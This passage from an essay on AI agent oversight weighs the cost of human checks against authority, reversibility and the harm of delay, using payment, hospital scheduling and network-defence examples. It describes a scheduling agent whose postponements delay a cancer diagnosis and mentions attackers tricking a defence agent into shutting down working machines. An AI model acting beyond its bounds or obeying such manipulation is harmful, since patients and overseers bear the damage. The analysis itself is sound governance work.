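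A regulator can also choose something between a six-month wait for the whole service and no wait. Suppose the $1 billion failure can happen only if the service can move customers' money, and that this feature accounts for $2 of the $10. The regulator could delay that feature and let the rest start immediately. A six-month delay would then cost $2.4 million, and testing would need to cut the chance of failure by only 0.24 percentage points to justify the delay.

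### Checks that follow authority and reversibility

Holding back one power is an example of a middle position, in which the checks on an agent depend on its authority and on whether its actions can be undone. This position draws on both critics and supporters of oversight. Jacobson and Solow would look at an agent's access and independence, and Hadfield and her co-authors want identity checks that get stricter as the stakes rise.

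The same arithmetic works for a single action. Suppose a person can check a payment in one minute, at a cost of 50 cents, and that one payment in 1,000 is wrong and the reviewer notices half of the wrong ones. A check is worth making if:

*chance of an error × chance of noticing it × loss that nobody can recover > cost of the check*

The check saves more than it costs on payments above $1,000 if nobody can recover the money, or above $10,000 if the bank can usually get back 90% of a mistaken payment. An agent that only drafts payments for a clerk to send would need little oversight beyond the clerk's. A hospital would need to check each time an agent tries to send a patient's records outside the hospital, or block the agent from sending them.

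People can easily misjudge what can be undone, though. A hospital agent that only rearranges appointments has little authority, and staff can move any appointment back. But if it keeps postponing patients who don't answer messages, doctors may find one patient's cancer three months late, and moving her appointment can't undo the delay to her treatment. The hospital should judge reversibility by what happens to the patient, and by whether anyone is likely to notice in time. A rule that the agent may not postpone an urgent referral would add almost no burden.

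A harder case is an agent that defends the same hospital's computers. At three in the morning, attackers get into the network and start locking 20 machines a minute. The agent can disconnect machines within seconds. The engineer on call needs 15 minutes to wake up, log in and understand what is happening, and by then the attackers will have locked 300.

The agent has authority over the whole network, and it could cause a death by disconnecting a monitor that would have shown a patient's heart stopping. Under the middle position, a person should therefore approve the action first. But the attackers' damage may be just as permanent, and waiting for the engineer means more of it. When the hospital decides when a check should happen, it therefore has to consider the harm done while the agent waits, as well as the agent's authority and whether its action can be reversed.

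Ambulance services already deal with this problem by letting paramedics give certain drugs without telephoning a doctor, under conditions that doctors have written down in advance. The hospital could similarly write rules that let the agent disconnect office computers immediately, require a nurse's agreement before it disconnects anything attached to a patient, and have it call the engineer in either case. People would still decide what the agent may do, but they would decide beforehand, when they have time to think.

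The hospital would have to practise this, since attackers might try to trick the agent into disconnecting machines that were working properly. Somebody would also have to keep the list of machines up to date. If a ward starts using an office computer to display heart monitor readings and nobody changes the list, the agent still has permission to switch that computer off.
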